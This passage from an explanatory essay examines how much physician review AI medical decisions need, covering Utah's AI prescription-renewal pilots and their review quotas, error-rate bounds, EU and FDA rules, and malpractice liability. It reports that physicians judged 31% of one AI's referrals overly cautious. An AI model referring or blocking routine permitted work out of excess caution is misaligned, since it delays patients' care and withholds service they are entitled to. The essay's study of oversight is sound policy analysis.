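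Rodman was also a senior author of both the Harvard emergency study and NOHARM, so one can believe the accuracy results and still want a physician to decide on treatment. He and Parsons describe the clinician's lasting role as accountability, which they consider real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A physician who signs hundreds of AI decisions a day without thinking about them would not meet that condition. Their argument therefore favours having physicians think carefully about a few decisions rather than sign off on every step.

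Part of the argument is that clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will have to answer for the result. The evidence for this is thin. In Liu and Wu's experiment, reminding physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference to their accuracy. But those physicians were diagnosing written cases and had no patient to see again, and Parsons and Rodman think that expecting to see a patient again affects which treatment a doctor chooses.

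### Which disputes more evidence could settle

The American Medical Association uses the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should support physicians, not replace them, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decision making, not supplant it. These positions concern the proper role of AI, so a new accuracy figure would not by itself refute them. A trial could, however, disprove the claim that AI with a physician is safer than AI alone.

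| Question | About | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a physician's check prevent more harm than it causes? | Facts | A randomised trial with and without the check |
| Are AI's errors more dangerous than physicians' errors? | Facts | A count of severe errors by both in the same patients |
| How much does examining the patient add? | Facts | A comparison with physicians who see the patient |
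| Which risks should this patient accept? | Responsibility | The patient's own choice, with advice |
| Who answers for a bad outcome? | Responsibility | Law and professional rules |

The two sides disagree mainly about treatment, and less about diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman could accept an AI that diagnoses alone, provided that a clinician is responsible for deciding what to do next. But Emanuel and his co-authors count recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases among the things AI already does better than physicians. An AI could be better at predicting the effects of each treatment and still have no standing to decide which effects matter most to the patient.

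Topol proposes a randomised trial comparing patient outcomes under AI alone, clinicians alone and the two together. He does not expect one soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models are still improving quickly. Emanuel and his co-authors add that liability, regulation and payment rules limit the testing of AI alone in real clinics. A hospital cannot run the AI-alone group until someone agrees to take responsibility for its mistakes, so the dispute over responsibility also delays finding out whether a physician's check improves on the AI alone. The planned Boston study avoids this problem by having physicians evaluate every patient independently, but that means it cannot show what happens to patients when nobody checks the AI.

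## Rules and pilots that say how much must be reviewed

Few rules set the share of an AI's decisions that a physician must check. European and American law mostly addresses whether a person could check the AI, rather than how often anyone does. Utah is an exception. Its agreements with several companies let AI issue prescriptions, and each sets a review quota that falls in stages.

### Utah's quota for prescription renewals

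Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, renews prescriptions for Utah patients who already take one of about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI compares the prescription with a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It then renews the drug for up to 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

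When an AI renews a prescription, another clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the AI takes only a narrow history and makes one treatment decision. Good results on renewals would be weak evidence of whether an AI could work up the 58-year-old woman with chest pain.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's medical board argued that renewing a prescription requires someone to reassess the patient and make sure the drug still works. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked for a suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

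The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the review quota in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians approve each prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

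The state has since made the first phase stricter. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must still approve the move to the second phase, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already reported a quota per drug class in January.

Two other pilots have similar stages. Legion Health renews some psychiatric drugs, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the terms. Nolla Health's AI does diagnose, but only non-severe acne, and it can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the patient numbers for Nolla's pilot.

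| Pilot | Approved before issue | All reviewed after issue | Later | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | A sample | Over 98% agreement with clinicians, then 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | A sample of at least 10% | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

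Doctronic's agreement contains no calculation to support the figures of 250, 1,000 or 5–10%. Its main evidence is the company's own study, which tested a different task from the one the state approved. In that study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%.

### What 250 cases without a serious error show

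Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − e)²⁵⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 1.2%

So the result would rule out a serious error rate much above 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. An AI that made a serious error in one renewal in 200 would still have a 29% chance of making none in the 250 renewals.

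This also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of them, the bound applies to e × d, so the bound on e is higher.

| Reviewed cases, no serious error found | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch 60% | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.33% |

The 30% column is not far-fetched, since physicians in the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages caught 25–35% of the planted errors.

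Counting each drug group separately is an improvement, because the approved list includes both vitamin D and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. If a tenth of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, 25 cases without an error would have left an upper bound of 11% on the error rate for the drugs where mistakes matter most. The drugs on the list fall into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can move to the next stage.

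Counting prescriptions instead of patients has the opposite effect. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misunderstands a patient's kidney disease, it may get all three renewals wrong, so three correct renewals for one patient are weaker evidence than correct renewals for three different patients. In the extreme case where 250 prescriptions came from 100 patients and every error depended on the patient, the bound would be about 3%.

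Results from the 250 cases also apply only to the version of the AI that handled them. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A version that refers fewer patients to physicians handles cases that the earlier one would have referred, so its count should arguably start again.

The monthly sample is likely to miss rare serious errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and five contain a serious error. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and if the reviewer catches 30% of the errors in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is about 14%. The acne pilot has a better safeguard, because a severe adverse event must be reported within 24 hours and returns the AI to full physician review, though someone first has to connect the event with the prescription.

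### Agreement as a measure of safety

Doctronic's first five months of results came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

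I would put more weight on the 91%.

The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the figure. Nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved, where any missed errors would be.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they would not have seen a new symptom that the AI failed to ask about. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents and rates the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

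Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious. The state welcomes such caution in a new system. Excess caution delays patients' care more often than it injures them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about the AI, but it is a problem for a quota based on agreement. Legion Health is allowed at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would not meet that limit, and the agreement rate between two careful physicians might not either.

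Poor checking can also help an AI reach a high pass mark. A reviewer who approves everything produces 100% agreement, whether the AI is good or bad. Utah could test whether reviewers catch errors by including invented patients with known errors in the first phase, when every renewal needs a signature before it goes out.

The acne pilot's second condition, no missed hard stops, is closer to a safety test. A hard stop is a reason the AI must not prescribe, such as pregnancy. But only patients who have a hard stop test this condition. If ten of the first 100 patients had one and the AI stopped for all ten, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%.

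### Laws that require the possibility of review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that needs outside assessment as a medical device. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system.

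It applies to the whole system, not to particular steps of a diagnosis. It doesn't specify whether review comes before or after the AI acts, or what share of outputs people must check. The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people generally have to confirm a match. Awareness also helps only modestly, since it reduced commission errors but not omission errors among Skitka's students.

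The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. Under either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of these devices.

In American law, the ability to review software's advice instead helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

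The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these conditions. A program that analyzes the chest-pain patient's ECG is a device, even if it clearly shows the basis for its output. One that analyzes her notes and suggests a second troponin test might be exempt, but not if the decision is so urgent that the doctor has no time to review the basis for the suggestion.

The test requires only that a clinician could check the AI's output, so nobody has to show that clinicians actually do. The physicians who sent faulty AI drafts unedited could have checked them too. Even a clear explanation of the output does not show a clinician that the AI failed to ask a relevant question.

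The guidance also relaxes an earlier position by tolerating software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This may be less risky than it sounds, because radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses than as a single one.

Utah's pilots fit this scheme poorly because the exemption is for software that advises professionals, and these systems deal with patients. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system was a device that needed FDA review. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot.

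### Whether regulators ask too much of the clinician

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these rely too heavily on individual clinicians. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), he, Rebecca Crootof and Margot Kaminski argue that combining a person with a machine creates a new system with its own failings. They say that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's failings tend to add a person and assume that the person will supply whatever the machine lacks. They think the law should specify what the person is there to do and ensure that the person has the time, information and authority to do it.

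In Utah's third phase, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but physicians will read only 5–10% of them. For the rest, the named physician is answerable without having checked the renewal. The agreement shields that physician from state discipline for relying on the AI, but patients can still sue.

The best reply is that only the clinician can check the individual case. A regulator can test an AI on thousands of records and still not know that this patient is pale and sweating. Many hospitals have no staff who could monitor an AI properly. Taking the duty away from clinicians before someone else has taken it on would leave some patients with no check.

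That strongly supports keeping the clinician, but only weakly supports relying on the clinician alone. A regulator could require developers and hospitals to measure what share of AI errors their reviewers catch, much as Utah requires a count of agreements, and to change the arrangement if that share is too low.

### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Reviewers also have their own legal liability to consider. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed version, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

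The participants were members of the public who read a short description, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury's discussion, so the figures do not predict verdicts. A doctor can still see from them which choice is easier to defend.

A doctor who dismisses an AI's warning and turns out to be wrong leaves a record that looks bad in court, while one who orders an unnecessary scan is rarely sued. Fear of liability should therefore make reviewers accept more of the AI's warnings, both right and wrong. It would do less to make them accept an AI's reassurance, because ordering a test anyway carries little legal risk. In the chest-pain case, that means fewer mistaken discharges and more needless admissions.

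It could also make the records that hospitals need to measure whether review works less reliable. A patient's lawyer would ask for a file that shows the doctor's first opinion, the AI's advice and the final decision. Doctors who know this may write a vaguer first opinion or reject an AI's plan without giving a reason, even though a rejection without a reason seldom leads the AI to correct its error. A hospital could reduce the problem by using invented patients to measure how often doctors catch AI errors, because those files cannot end up in a malpractice lawsuit.
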